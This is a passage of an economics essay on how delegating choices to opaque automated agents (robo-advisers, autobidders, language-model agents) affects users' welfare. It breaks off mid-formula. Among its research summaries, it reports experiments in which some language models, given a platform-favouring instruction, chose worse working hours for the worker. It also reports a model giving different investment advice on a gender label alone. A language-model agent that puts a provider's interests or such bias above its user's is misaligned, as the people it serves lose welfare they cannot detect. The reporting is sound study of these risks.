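# Delegating Decisions to Automated Agents That Users Do Not Understand: Effects on Welfare

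## Delegation, oversight and welfare

Delegation means letting another party choose and act on one's behalf, whereas taking advice leaves the choice with the person who asked. People have long delegated to brokers, purchasing managers and estate agents. They now also delegate to automated agents, meaning software that takes actions with economic consequences for a user, such as buying shares, bidding for advertising space or booking a room. Most users cannot follow how such software reaches its decisions, and this may affect their welfare. Welfare here means how well off people are by their own preferences, counting fees, risk and time.

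A robo-adviser, for example, builds and trades a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. A saver who uses one can see her balance, holdings and fee, but she cannot see why her answers led to 70 per cent in shares rather than 50, whether the provider earns more from the funds in her portfolio than from rival funds, or how she would have fared elsewhere over the same years.

A shop owner who advertises online may use an autobidder, software that sets bids based on the advertiser's goal. The owner enters a budget and a return-on-spend target, such as an average of at least four dollars in sales for each dollar of advertising. A dashboard shows total spending, clicks and the sales that the platform credits to the ads. The owner never sees the individual auctions or the rival bids, and cannot tell how many of the credited customers would have come without the ads. The company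 that runs the auctions may also supply the autobidder.

A language-model agent takes requests in ordinary language, acts through software tools and can explain its choices fluently. A shopper who uses one to book a hotel room still does not see the hotels it never considered, any commission behind the booking, or what it revealed to sellers. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) found that sellers could infer a shopper's willingness to pay almost one-for-one from the buying agent's side of the conversation.

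### Three kinds of ignorance

A user may not know how an agent works, whom it serves or how well it performed, and each of these problems can occur without the others. An index fund investor may understand nothing about how the fund trades but can still quickly check its return against the index. A saver could read all of a robo-adviser's trading code and still not know that a fund company pays the provider.

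Results are often the hardest thing to judge because they depend partly on luck. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2024) let people delegate a choice among lotteries to one of five earlier participants. When people saw each candidate's past earnings and ratings for decision quality and risk, the most popular candidate, who received about 30 per cent of the delegations, had a low quality rating and the highest earnings, which were mostly due to chance.

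Oversight is the user's ability to see what the agent does, judge it and correct it. An override button provides only part of this. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and argue that real authority depends on who has the information. A shop owner who can change any of the agent's bids but doesn't know which ones are wrong has formal authority but little real authority.

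If an agent always picks what its user would have picked with full information, the user loses nothing by not understanding it and saves the hours that understanding would have taken. Ignorance harms users when it leads them to keep an agent they should have dropped, refuse one that would have helped, or leave a setting alone that they would have changed had they understood it. It may also harm them more slowly, because providers have less reason to offer good service when customers cannot tell it from bad.

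### What goes into the account

To judge whether delegation has helped someone, one has to add up several things:

change in welfare = better decisions + time saved − fees − poor fit − conflicts of interest ± market reactions

The benchmark for an agent is what the user would have done alone, not a perfect choice. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, a study of taxation when agents make people's work decisions, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) point out that if a user already chooses perfectly, an agent choosing from the same options can at best do equally well. Its gains must come from avoiding the user's mistakes, saving the user effort, or reaching options the user could not. The same agent can therefore be well worth its price to a novice but not to an expert.

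Poor fit means that the agent pursues a wrong version of the user's wishes. This may happen because the user cannot put those wishes fully into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which subjects made 13 choices and also wrote a prompt describing what they wanted. One agent received the choices and another received the prompt, and each then predicted the subject's later choices. The agent given the past choices predicted more accurately overall, though results varied a great deal between subjects. Subjects whose choices departed furthest from expected-utility theory, the textbook account of choice under risk, seemed to benefit most from providing choices instead of a prompt.

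The agent may also misunderstand the options. *Choice via AI* (2026) models software that recommends from a menu it has misread and may pick something unavailable. Even when a user's wishes are stated perfectly, the agent may miscalculate which option best meets them. Zhang and colleagues asked five language models to rank working weeks by a worker's welfare. When a welfare score was displayed beside each option, the models ranked the best option first in all 89 valid answers. When they were given only the formula for the score, they did so in 26 of 90.

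A conflict of interest arises when the agent's provider earns more from a choice that is worse for the user. From outside, it can look just like poor fit, because the saver holds too much cash in both cases. Better information about the user corrects poor fit but may not resolve a conflict of interest, since the agent may already represent the user's wishes accurately and still put the provider's earnings first.

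Market reactions can raise or lower total welfare. Agents that compare more sellers may push prices down, and sellers who learn how the agents choose may push them up again. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, set out the conditions under which agents' errors leave prices unchanged: each consumer must be small relative to the market, and the errors must be independent of each other and average zero. The errors could easily be correlated if many people use the same few models, and they do not average zero if an agent favours certain marketplaces. The resulting prices also affect consumers in the same market who have no agent, so a full account of welfare has to include them.

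### Why an agent's choices do not reveal what the user wanted

Economists usually infer welfare from choices. If someone chose A when she could have had B, they infer that she preferred A. When an automated agent chooses for her, A may reflect her wishes, the agent's interpretation of them, the provider's interests or an error, and economists cannot tell which from the purchase record.

Even when agents choose the best option for their users, companies may not learn why users wanted it. In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) imagines two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and at current prices the same hotel suits both best. The bookings are identical, so the hotel company cannot tell whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links. Gupta also ran synthetic tasks with two small models, which picked the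 best option in 73 and 56 per cent of them. He could not answer any of his product questions from the models' logged choices, or from those of a comparison program that always chose optimally. More accurate agents would therefore not fix the problem by themselves, at least with the amount of data in his test.

Gupta acknowledges that human choices can also be ambiguous in this way, and behavioural economists have argued for decades that people do not always choose what is good for them. Delegation adds another party, which has its own rule for turning the user's wishes into actions.

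Zhang and colleagues work out what follows for income tax. A government sees what people earn but not how productive they are or how much they mind working. The standard theory copes by assuming that workers choose their own hours. A worker who has chosen well is at the point where one more dollar of earnings would be just worth the effort, so a small change in her hours in response to a tax neither helps nor hurts her, to a first approximation. Let an agent pick the hours and this no longer holds. The quantity that matters is

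ξ = u′(c)(1 − T′) − v′(ℓ)/w

where c is her consumption, ℓ her hours, w what she produces per hour, T′ the marginal tax rate, u the value she puts on consumption and v the burden of work. The first term is what the take-home part of an extra dollar is worth to her, and the second is what earning it costs her in effort. When she chooses for herself, ξ is zero. If the agent overworks her it is negative, and if the agent finds her too little work it is positive.

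In a hypothetical case, two couriers each earn $800 a week from shifts that an app selects. When taxes rise, the app cuts their shifts so that each earns $780. The tax office has the same figures for both couriers, but the cut itself benefits one, who had more shifts than she wanted, and leaves the other, who already wanted more, worse off.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen across a whole economy. They construct two economies with the same preferences, spread of productivity and taxes, but different hidden rules connecting wishes to actions. Incomes and responses to tax are also the same in both, yet the same reform affects welfare differently. They get the same result when they hold the agents' rule fixed and vary what workers truly want. In both cases, economists cannot distinguish the two economies using ordinary income data, however much they collect.

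Their laboratory experiment suggests that hidden execution rules do differ between models. Five models chose among 27 possible working weeks, each shown with its welfare score. When told to serve the worker, they picked the highest-scoring week in all 450 runs. The researchers then added an instruction favouring the platform's interest in completed work and ran each model 720 times. Claude still chose the best option in 711 runs. GPT-mini chose longer hours in 196 runs and shorter hours in 11. Qwen chose longer hours in 132 runs and shorter hours in 92, so its average departure was only 0.15 hours a week. An analyst looking at average hours would take Qwen for a nearly faithful agent, although it departed from the best option in 31 per cent of its runs. The workers were fictional and the researchers wrote the welfare score, so the experiment does not measure what real workers lose.

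People's decision to use an agent may not mean that it helps them. In one task in an experiment by Freer and colleagues, participants chose between a lottery paying 100 on heads and nothing on tails, and the same lottery with heads and tails swapped. Skill could not matter, yet about half of the 589 participants delegated the choice, at a price of 10 pence or £1. The researchers concluded that delegation was mostly not worth its price even in the harder tasks, and attributed much of it to people's wish to avoid the decision or the blame for it. Relief from deciding may be worth something to people, in which case some of that money was well spent. These participants delegated to other people rather than to software, but it seems no safer to infer benefit from use when the agent is software.

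*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that if AI systems help to form the preferences they then satisfy, a user may be no better off even when she gets exactly what she wants. Measuring welfare by people's own preferences then requires deciding which preferences count as their own. The paper proposes counting informed preferences that a person endorses on reflection and remains free to revise.

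Better records can recover part of the information that delegation hides. In a follow-up, Gupta had the models report the strongest preference in each user's instructions, which settled three of nine product questions for each model. A simple program that copied the preferences from the instructions settled seven. Zhang and colleagues recommend surveying desired hours and logging what the agent recommended, what the user overrode and what finally happened. Judging whether an agent helped its users requires a benchmark of this sort that is independent of the agent's own choices, and adoption, retention and completed transactions are not adequate substitutes.

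### The standard model of delegation

The usual model for weighing an agent's knowledge against its bias goes back to Bengt Holmström's work of the late 1970s, which *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, treats as the foundation of the field. Let θ be the best action for the user, for instance the right share of her savings to hold in stocks. She knows only its average and its variance σ². If the action taken is a, she loses (a − θ)², so large errors hurt her far more than small ones. If she decides alone, her best choice is the average value of θ, and her expected loss is σ². The agent knows θ but picks θ + b, where b is its bias, so her loss from delegating is b². She should delegate when b² is smaller than σ², meaning that the agent's bias would hurt her less than her own ignorance. The bias b can represent poor fit or a conflict of interest. The model leaves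 out fees, time and market reactions.

Asking the agent for advice and keeping the decision can be worse for the user than delegating, because an adviser who expects the client to correct for bias has a reason to be vague. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applied the model to financial advisers, with θ equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a bias of 0.1, its formulas give a loss of 0.083 for a client who decides alone, 0.031 for one who takes advice and corrects for the bias, and 0.010 for one who delegates. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed more generally that delegation beats communication while the conflict is not too large relative to the user's uncertainty. It also found that keeping a veto usually makes the user worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. However, *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found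 cases in which keeping control and asking for advice is better when the user does not know the bias.

People who use an automated agent usually don't know its bias, and an example with made-up numbers shows what disclosure and control can each do about this. Suppose σ² is 9 and the bias b is either 0 or 4 with equal probability. The user may be told b before she decides whether to delegate, given a correction lever that shifts the agent's action by an amount she chooses, or both.

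| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0 | Loss if b = 4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Blind delegation | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Disclosure, with the choice to decline | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Correction lever without disclosure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and correction lever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blind delegation is slightly better than deciding alone, so a sensible user accepts it. With disclosure, she keeps the unbiased agent and declines the biased one, but she then loses the biased agent's information. With the lever alone, she does best by shifting every action down by 2, the average bias. This halves her expected loss but introduces an error when the agent is unbiased. With both, she shifts the biased agent's actions down by 4 and leaves the unbiased agent's actions unchanged, which reduces her loss to zero.

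Disclosure alone saves 3.5 and the lever alone saves 4, but together they save 8, so in this model disclosure and control save more than the sum of their separate savings. The surplus is small at these numbers but grows when the user is more ignorant. If σ² is 20, disclosure alone saves nothing, because the user would delegate even to an agent that she knew to be biased by 4, but disclosure still saves her 4 when added to the lever.

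Real users seldom have such exact control. More often they can set a limit, such as a budget or a maximum price, and let the agent choose freely within it. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, treat choosing a set of permitted actions as the general form of control when the user cannot commit to payments that depend on what the agent does. With θ between 0 and 1 and a known bias b of no more than one half, Holmström's solution is a cap at 1 − b. At a bias of 0.3, the loss is 0.090 under free delegation, 0.083 if the user decides alone, and 0.054 under delegation with a cap of 0.7. The cap makes delegation better than deciding alone, but the user needs to know the bias to set it.

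Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, extend this to AI agents of unknown bias. With full discretion, the user's loss is the squared average bias plus the variance of the bias, which in the numerical example is 4 + 4 = 8. Reducing one part does not change the value of reducing the other. Under the best cap, by contrast, a lower average bias makes it more valuable to narrow the range of possible biases, and vice versa. When the average bias is already high, narrowing the range can leave the user worse off, because a cap restrains the worst agents while the best ones use their freedom well. However, telling the user the bias of her particular agent before she sets the cap cannot hurt her so long as the agent does not adjust.

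The agent may adjust to users' corrections, or its provider may adjust it. In Ottaviani's model, a share p of an adviser's clients recognize the bias and correct for it, while the rest follow the recommendation literally. The adviser therefore raises the recommendation from θ + b to θ + b/(1 − p). If half the clients correct, the amount added to θ doubles. Those clients still lose nothing, but the clients who follow literally lose four times as much as before. Ottaviani suspects that the damage may be milder when the client's investment is capped. Even so, the lever in the example is fully effective only if the agent's provider does not expect users to use it.

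## Automated investing and what happened to its clients

Robo-advisers have managed savings since the mid-2000s, so economists can compare clients' portfolios before and after delegation. On average the portfolios became better diversified, and people who had invested poorly on their own gained the most. But most of these studies measure how good a portfolio is and provide less evidence on whether it suits its owner.

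### From questionnaire to trades

A client of Wealthfront, a US robo-adviser with no human advisers, first answers questions about her age, income, liquid assets and background, and about how she would make some hypothetical investment decisions. The software then gives her a risk score from 0.5 to 10, in steps of 0.5. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo advisors and access to wealth management*, explain that two clients with the same score get the same portfolio, so facts about a client's life affect her investments only through her score.

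Each score has its own target mix of ten exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. The funds cover US and foreign shares, several kinds of bonds, property and commodities. Robo-advisers generally find such a mix by mean-variance optimisation, a method that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The software uses each asset's expected return, volatility and correlations with the other assets to find the mix with the highest expected return at each level of risk. These inputs are estimates, and small errors in them can produce lopsided portfolios, so many providers adjust the estimates towards more moderate values. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, note that providers typically do not disclose the exact details.

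The provider's own interests can also influence decisions at this stage. If a company earns money on its clients' cash, it profits when they hold more of it. This was the issue in a case that US regulators brought against Schwab.

Once the client accepts the plan, the software buys the funds without asking her to approve each trade. It then keeps the portfolio near its target. Suppose she starts with $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 20 per cent. Shares will then make up 64 per cent of her portfolio, and the software will sell $4,800 of them to return to 60 per cent. The robo-adviser at Vanguard, a large US fund company, checks portfolios every quarter and trades only when they have moved well away from the target. The target may also change. Wealthfront holds fewer shares for older clients and more for wealthier ones.

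Some robo-advisers also offer tax-loss harvesting. Suppose a client bought a fund for $10,000 and it has fallen to $8,000. The software sells it, records a $2,000 loss that she can set against other taxable gains, and buys a similar fund so that her portfolio barely changes. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, she saves $400 this year. If the new fund later rises to $10,000 and she sells it, she will owe tax on a $2,000 gain, so she has mostly postponed the tax. US law also disallows the loss if she buys a substantially identical fund within 30 days, even through another broker whose records the robo-adviser cannot access.

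### The cost of a wrong risk score

In the simplest case, an investor divides her money between shares and a safe asset such as treasury bills. The standard formula for the best proportion to hold in shares, which Robert Merton derived in 1969, is

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ is the expected return on shares, r is the safe return, σ is the volatility of shares and γ is the investor's risk aversion. Someone with a γ of 4 should hold half as much in shares as someone with a γ of 2. Robo-advisers do not necessarily use this formula, but a risk score does the same job as γ.

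Suppose that shares return 5 percentage points a year more than the safe asset on average, that their volatility is 16 per cent, and that the client's true γ is 4. She should hold 0.05 / (4 × 0.0256), or 49 per cent, in shares. Economists measure what this is worth to her by its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that she would like just as much as the risky portfolio. Her gain over holding only the safe asset is

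w(μ − r) − ½γw²σ²

The first term is the extra return she can expect, and the second is the return she would give up to avoid the risk. With 49 per cent in shares, she can expect an extra 2.44 points a year and would give up 1.22 to avoid the risk, so her net gain is 1.22 points.

Now suppose her answers lead the software to treat her γ as 2 and put 98 per cent of her money in shares. The expected extra return doubles to 4.88 points, but the cost of the risk quadruples, also to 4.88. Her net gain is zero, so she would be just as well off with everything in treasury bills.

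| γ the software uses | Proportion in shares | Expected extra return | Volatility | Gain to a client whose γ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24% | 1.22 points | 3.9% | 0.92 points |
| 4 (correct) | 49% | 2.44 points | 7.8% | 1.22 points |
| 3 | 65% | 3.26 points | 10.4% | 1.09 points |
| 2 | 98% | 4.88 points | 15.6% | 0 |

As in the standard model of delegation, the client's loss grows with the square of the error in the proportion held in shares. A small misreading of γ therefore does little harm. If the software uses 3 instead of the correct value of 4, she loses only 0.14 points a year. Large errors do much more harm, especially when they lead to too much risk. Values of 8 and 2 are both wrong by a factor of two, but her loss is four times as large with 2 as with 8.

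She may not notice, because in a rising market the portfolio with 98 per cent in shares will earn about twice as much as the one she should have had. The Sharpe ratio, the most common measure of investment quality, would not reveal the problem either, because it does not measure whether the client is taking the right amount of risk. It is the return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, and it is 0.31 in every row of the table.

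### Vanguard's clients before and after

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024, *Journal of Financial Economics*) examined more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard and joined its robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017. The service was then the largest of its kind, with $115 billion under management by early 2019. Its clients were older and richer than most savers, with a median age of 65 and a median portfolio of about $408,000.

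| Average across clients | Before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Annual cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| Expected return above the risk-free rate | 3.22% | 3.03% |
| Volatility | 9.29% | 7.82% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.329 | 0.382 |

The average Sharpe ratio rose by 16.1 per cent. Expected returns fell slightly, so the improvement came from lower risk. The risk from holding particular assets fell by 27.6 per cent. Investors can remove this risk by diversifying, whereas they can expect a reward for bearing risk that affects the whole market.

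The last three rows of the table, which cover about 38,000 of the clients, are based on expected returns rather than what those clients earned. Rossi and Utkus estimated how strongly each holding had moved with a world share index between 1990 and 2017, and calculated its expected return from the index's average return. This method is sensible because actual returns over a year or two are mostly luck, but the result depends on the choice of index. When they used an index of US shares instead, the improvement was 12.4 per cent. The world index gives better results for a service that moves its clients into foreign funds.

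Many of these clients also had money elsewhere and could have undone the changes there, so Rossi and Utkus looked separately at about 8,000 people who seemed to keep nearly all their financial wealth at Vanguard. They found an improvement of 15.3 per cent for this group.

Clients paid more on average even though their fund costs fell from 0.23 to 0.10 per cent a year, because Vanguard charged a separate advisory fee of 0.30 per cent on balances below $5 million. With the fee, the average total cost rose to about 0.40 per cent a year. On a $400,000 portfolio, the annual cost rose from $920 to $1,600.

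The researchers' expected returns leave out fund costs and the service's fee, so we can use the certainty equivalent formula to estimate roughly whether the service was worth its price. For a client with a γ of 4, moving from the average portfolio before joining to the average one afterwards is worth about 0.31 percentage points a year. Subtracting the extra cost of 0.17 points leaves 0.14, or about $570 a year on $400,000. A client with a γ below about 2.9 would lose slightly, because she values the reduction in risk less than the return she gives up and the extra cost. These estimates treat every client as average and leave out the value of the retirement and cash-flow planning that came with the service.

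They also leave out clients' time. Clients spent about 90 extra minutes on Vanguard's website in the month they joined, presumably to see what the service was doing. Later they spent about 30 minutes a month less than before they joined, or six hours a year. Rossi and Utkus value this saving at $431 a year, using an estimated wage of $72 an hour. They assume that clients were still working, although half were 65 or older. If the estimate is right, including it lowers the break-even γ on a $400,000 portfolio from about 2.9 to 2.

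#### What the comparison leaves open

Clients chose to join the service, and some might have changed their investments anyway. Of roughly 319,000 people who showed an interest, 31 per cent signed up, and people whose portfolios had recently done badly were somewhat more likely to do so. Rossi and Utkus therefore call their results descriptive rather than causal. They add that clients did not know the algorithm in advance, so the new portfolios must be largely the service's work. This is persuasive about the portfolios, but we still do not know what the same people would have done without the service. Someone ready to hand over her investments might have bought a target-date fund, a single fund that reduces risk as its owner nears retirement, and got much of the same diversification without the advisory fee.

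A human adviser explained the plan to each of these clients before they joined, and clients with more than $500,000 had their own adviser. People were about 7 percentage points more likely to sign up when an adviser scheduled an appointment in the month they began to enrol. The study therefore cannot separate the algorithm's role from the advisers', especially in persuading people to delegate and reassuring them afterwards. Utkus worked in research at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant there to use the data. Both declare no conflict of interest.

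The study also cannot show whether clients ended up with the right amount of risk. A year before joining, the middle 80 per cent of clients held between 25 and 100 per cent of their portfolios in shares. Afterwards the range was 40 to 85 per cent. The service may have corrected portfolios that had too little or too much in shares, or it may have treated people with different needs too much alike, since it had only five basic plans for how a client's risk should change over time. Sharpe ratios would improve in either case. Similar portfolios may also lead to similar trades, which can affect other investors.

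### Who gained

The improvement at Vanguard varied widely between clients. The 5th percentile of clients' Sharpe ratios rose from 0.078 before joining to 0.314 afterwards, while the 95th percentile rose only from 0.404 to 0.424. Rossi and Utkus used a machine-learning model to find which of 14 characteristics best predicted a client's improvement. The proportion of the client's portfolio previously held in shares accounted for 78 per cent of the model's predictive power, and people who had held no shares improved the most. Sex and length of time with Vanguard made almost no difference.

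D'Acunto and his co-authors found a sharper divide among customers of an Indian brokerage. In July 2015 the firm introduced a free tool that loaded a customer's shares, added up to 15 widely traded ones, and used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio. The customer could carry out all the suggested trades with one click. Unlike Vanguard's clients, these investors approved the trades themselves, and the median user ran the tool only once.

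Customers who had held one or two shares roughly doubled that number, and their returns improved. Customers who had held more than ten reduced the number slightly. They also traded more and paid more in fees, without earning better returns. Across all users, monthly trading fees rose by 155 rupees, about 15 per cent. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) reached the same broad conclusion in the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, although they found that volatility did fall somewhat for the well-diversified group.

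The tool also seems to have slightly improved users' own habits. Investors tend to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost, a tendency economists call the disposition effect. In the working paper, D'Acunto and colleagues measured it as the proportion of gains that investors cashed in minus the proportion of losses. This difference was about 2 percentage points before customers used the tool and fell by about 0.6 points afterwards. Some of the fall may reflect trades that the tool suggested.

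People who try a new tool may have been about to change their behaviour anyway. To account for this, the researchers looked at days when the brokerage's staff telephoned customers to promote the tool, and compared customers who answered and used it during the call with those who did not pick up. The number of shares still rose among people who had held fewer than five, and the disposition effect still fell, but the reduction in volatility disappeared, which casts some doubt on the main benefit found in the simple before-and-after comparison. The telephone comparison is also imperfect, because everyone in the first group agreed to use the tool, while some in the second would have refused.

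Both studies fit the rule that an agent's value depends on what the user would have done without it. Poorer savers might therefore gain the most, but they often cannot open an account. Until July 2015, Wealthfront required at least $5,000, which was more than the liquid wealth of 37 per cent of US investors. It then cut the minimum to $500 without warning, so Reher and Sokolinski could see who the old minimum had excluded.

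The proportion of clients with liquid assets between $1,000 and $42,000 was about twice as high among new clients as among earlier ones, an increase of 16 percentage points. These clients were in the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution. Over half of the earlier clients in this group had invested exactly $5,000, the minimum at the time, which suggests that many of them had to invest more than they wanted. People in the poorest fifth still did not join.

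Reher and Sokolinski then used a model of lifetime saving to estimate that access was worth the equivalent of 0.8 per cent more lifetime consumption to the new clients. Clients over 55 gained 1.7 per cent and those under 35 gained 0.6 per cent, mainly because many of the younger clients would soon have saved $5,000 anyway. Without better diversification, the overall gain would have been 70 per cent smaller. Wealthfront charged no management fee on accounts under $10,000, so most of these clients got the service almost free. A provider that charged small savers would leave them with less.

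The estimate depends on 1,913 comparisons between a Wealthfront portfolio and one that an investor had chosen. All the investors had used Wealthfront's free online tool to review their holdings. Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"*, Reuter (2022) warned that it is hard to extrapolate from these self-selected investors to everyone who might be offered the service. Reher and Sokolinski expect less sophisticated people to be less likely to join but to gain more if they do. Separating these two effects requires an experiment in which researchers offer advice to people at random and record who refuses it.

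### When people can refuse the advice

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran such an experiment, which Chak, Croxson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robo-Advice for Borrower Repayment Decisions*. It concerned debts rather than investments, which makes the results easier to judge. The cheapest way to repay a set of loans can be calculated, whereas the best way to invest depends on a person's attitude to risk and on guesses about the future.

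In one problem, participants had £1,000 to divide among three loans. They owed £1,040.55 at an annual rate of 22.5 per cent, £466.74 at 45.9 per cent and £879.04 at 49.5 per cent. The best plan is to pay off the loan with the highest rate and put the remaining £120.96 towards the one with the next highest. The month's interest is then £28.81, compared with £45.57 if everything goes to the largest loan, which has the lowest rate. Harder problems added minimum payments, late fees and irrelevant information.

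The 3,423 participants each solved three problems alone. Some were then offered automated advice on the next three, either free or at a price, while a control group received no advice. Those who accepted saw the best answer on the screen and could keep or change it. Everyone solved the last three problems alone. Participants' pay depended on how well they did.

People working alone gave up, on average, 21.9 per cent of the savings they could have made. In the problem above, that would be about £3.70 of a possible £16.76. Free advice reduced the loss by 19.6 percentage points among those who used it, but by 14.6 points among everyone offered it. People turned down the advice in about a quarter of the problems, and 5.7 per cent of those who took it then changed the answer, which could only make it worse. Low trust in algorithms was strongly associated with overriding the advice.

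Participants with the weakest financial knowledge were more eager for the advice and gained the most from it. This is encouraging because the researchers had worried that these people would trust it least. But on average, participants were willing to pay more for the advice than it saved them. Chak and colleagues suggest that participants may have underestimated their own ability or wanted to avoid the effort, much like the people in Freer and colleagues' experiment who paid others to choose for them.

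Using the advice did not teach people to manage without it. In the last three problems, the control group improved most, because its members had had more practice. Explaining the reasoning behind the advice did not noticeably help. A user who relies on an agent may therefore get no better at judging it, even when she sees a correct answer each time. Investors face a harder task than these participants, who knew that the advice was optimal and that nobody stood to gain by misleading them.

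Investors can refuse or ignore advice too, and researchers disagree about how much this costs them. Rossi and Utkus think that automatic trading is crucial, and cite a German study in which very few households followed unbiased advice. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) found that users can do well with less automation. It studied a robo-adviser that the fund manager Amundi offers for French employee savings plans. The robo-adviser proposes a portfolio and alerts investors when their holdings drift too far from the target, but they decide whether to act. After the alerts, investors stayed closer to their targets and earned higher returns. Bianchi and Brière calculated that automatic rebalancing would have raised returns only slightly more, so keeping control cost these investors little on average.

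Much of the difference may be because the German households had to act on a full set of recommendations, whereas Amundi's users had already chosen a target and needed only an occasional reminder. Bianchi and Brière found stronger effects among people with smaller portfolios and lower previous returns, in line with the Indian and American results. In an earlier draft, they estimated the gain at 3 to 4 percentage points a year after adjusting for extra risk. A lasting gain that large is hard to believe, since the average Vanguard portfolio had an expected return only about 3 points above the risk-free rate. The data covered only 2016 to 2018, and Brière works for Amundi.

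### Financial advice from language models

Robo-advisers ask every client the same questions. With a language model, the user decides what to mention and how to ask, so two people in the same position may get different advice. According to industry surveys, more than half of adults in the United States and Britain have used such models for financial guidance.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write a prompt describing their finances and requesting advice on spending and investing. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice throughout their lives. For each year of a simulated life, they took a prompt written by a participant of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with those of the simulated person, and sent it to an AI model. A second request turned the written answer into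 amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then moved forward a year, with random changes in earnings, employment and asset prices. The main results come from GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

The advice was mostly sound and, on the whole, would bring people closer to what economists recommend. The researchers had thought that models might instead flatter users or confirm their existing habits. Over 99 per cent of the simulated people would own shares, mainly through diversified funds, and would hold fewer as they aged beyond 45. Nearly everyone over 30 would have substantial savings, whereas many of the real respondents had little. Individual shares, gold and cryptocurrency each made up only a few per cent of the recommended portfolios.

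The model did less well when circumstances changed. It recommended that people who had lost their jobs cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings to draw on, and that retired people spend too little. It also let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them, which robo-advisers do automatically. The researchers then replaced the users' prompts with a detailed one of their own, which gave all the relevant facts and referred to economic theory. This improved the spending advice but not the rebalancing, so the problem lay partly in what users asked and partly in the model itself.

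Differences between users' prompts also added up over time. Simulated people had about 5 per cent more wealth at retirement when the prompts came from men, from people with high financial literacy, or from people who had used AI for financial advice before. For men and the financially literate, this was because the model recommended holding more in shares. To find out why men and women got different advice, the researchers took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added a label such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from what men and women wrote, and the other third from the model's response to the label alone.

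More wealth at retirement does not necessarily mean greater welfare, since it comes partly from taking more risk. If women on average want less risk and say so, a lower proportion in shares may be right for them. It is harder to justify giving women and men different answers to the same question. A woman whose tolerance for risk matches a man's would then get a portfolio that fits her less well, and she could not discover this from her own conversation with the model. Choukhmane and colleagues expect much of the variation between users to persist as models improve, because it comes from differences in the questions people ask.

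These outcomes are simulated for people who always follow the advice. In the British experiment, people refused free and correct advice about a quarter of the time. An agent that trades for its user would remove that obstacle, and Robinhood, a US broker, has begun to offer accounts for AI agents. Neither Choukhmane and colleagues nor the robo-adviser studies measured returns in real accounts that language-model agents trade. Judging such returns would also require knowing how much risk each user wanted to take, because an agent that wrongly puts almost all of a cautious saver's money into shares will look successful while the market is rising.

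## Automated bidding in advertising auctions

The price in an advertising auction depends on what the other bidders do, whereas a robo-adviser buys funds at prices that its client's order hardly affects. In online advertising, most of those other bidders are also software. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that autobidders handle more than 80 per cent of online advertising traffic.

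An older bidding agent, eBay's proxy bidder, is simple enough for any user to understand. A buyer enters the most she would pay for an item, such as $80. The software bids just enough to keep her in the lead and stops at her maximum. If the next-highest maximum is $60 and bids rise in steps of $1, she wins at $61. eBay publishes the rule, and the bid history lets her check the result. She still has to trust that the rival bids are genuine. A seller can push her price towards $80 by bidding on his own item through a friend, although eBay forbids this.

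The outcome is close to that of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Her best plan is to bid the $80 that the item is worth to her. A lower bid could lose her the item at a price she would have been willing to pay, and it would not reduce the price if she still won. A higher bid could only add wins in which she pays more than the item is worth to her. Economists call an auction truthful when bidding one's true value is the best plan.

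In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. An advertiser who values an ad slot at $80 should therefore bid less than $80, but how much less depends on what she expects her rivals to bid. Google's ad exchange switched to first-price auctions in September 2019.

### How an autobidder turns a target into bids

A shop that advertises online may enter thousands of auctions a day, one each time somebody searches or opens a page. Without automation, it sets one bid for each search term. According to *AiAds* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which describes the automated system at the Chinese search company Baidu, this works badly because the value of a search depends on the time, the place and the person searching, but the bid stays the same. Small businesses also rarely have staff who can keep adjusting the bids. An autobidder predicts what each opportunity is worth, usually from the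 chance that the person will click and then buy, and bids separately in each auction.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey whose authors all worked at Google, set out the autobidder's problem. In its most common form, the software chooses which auctions to win so as to

maximise Σ vⱼxⱼ

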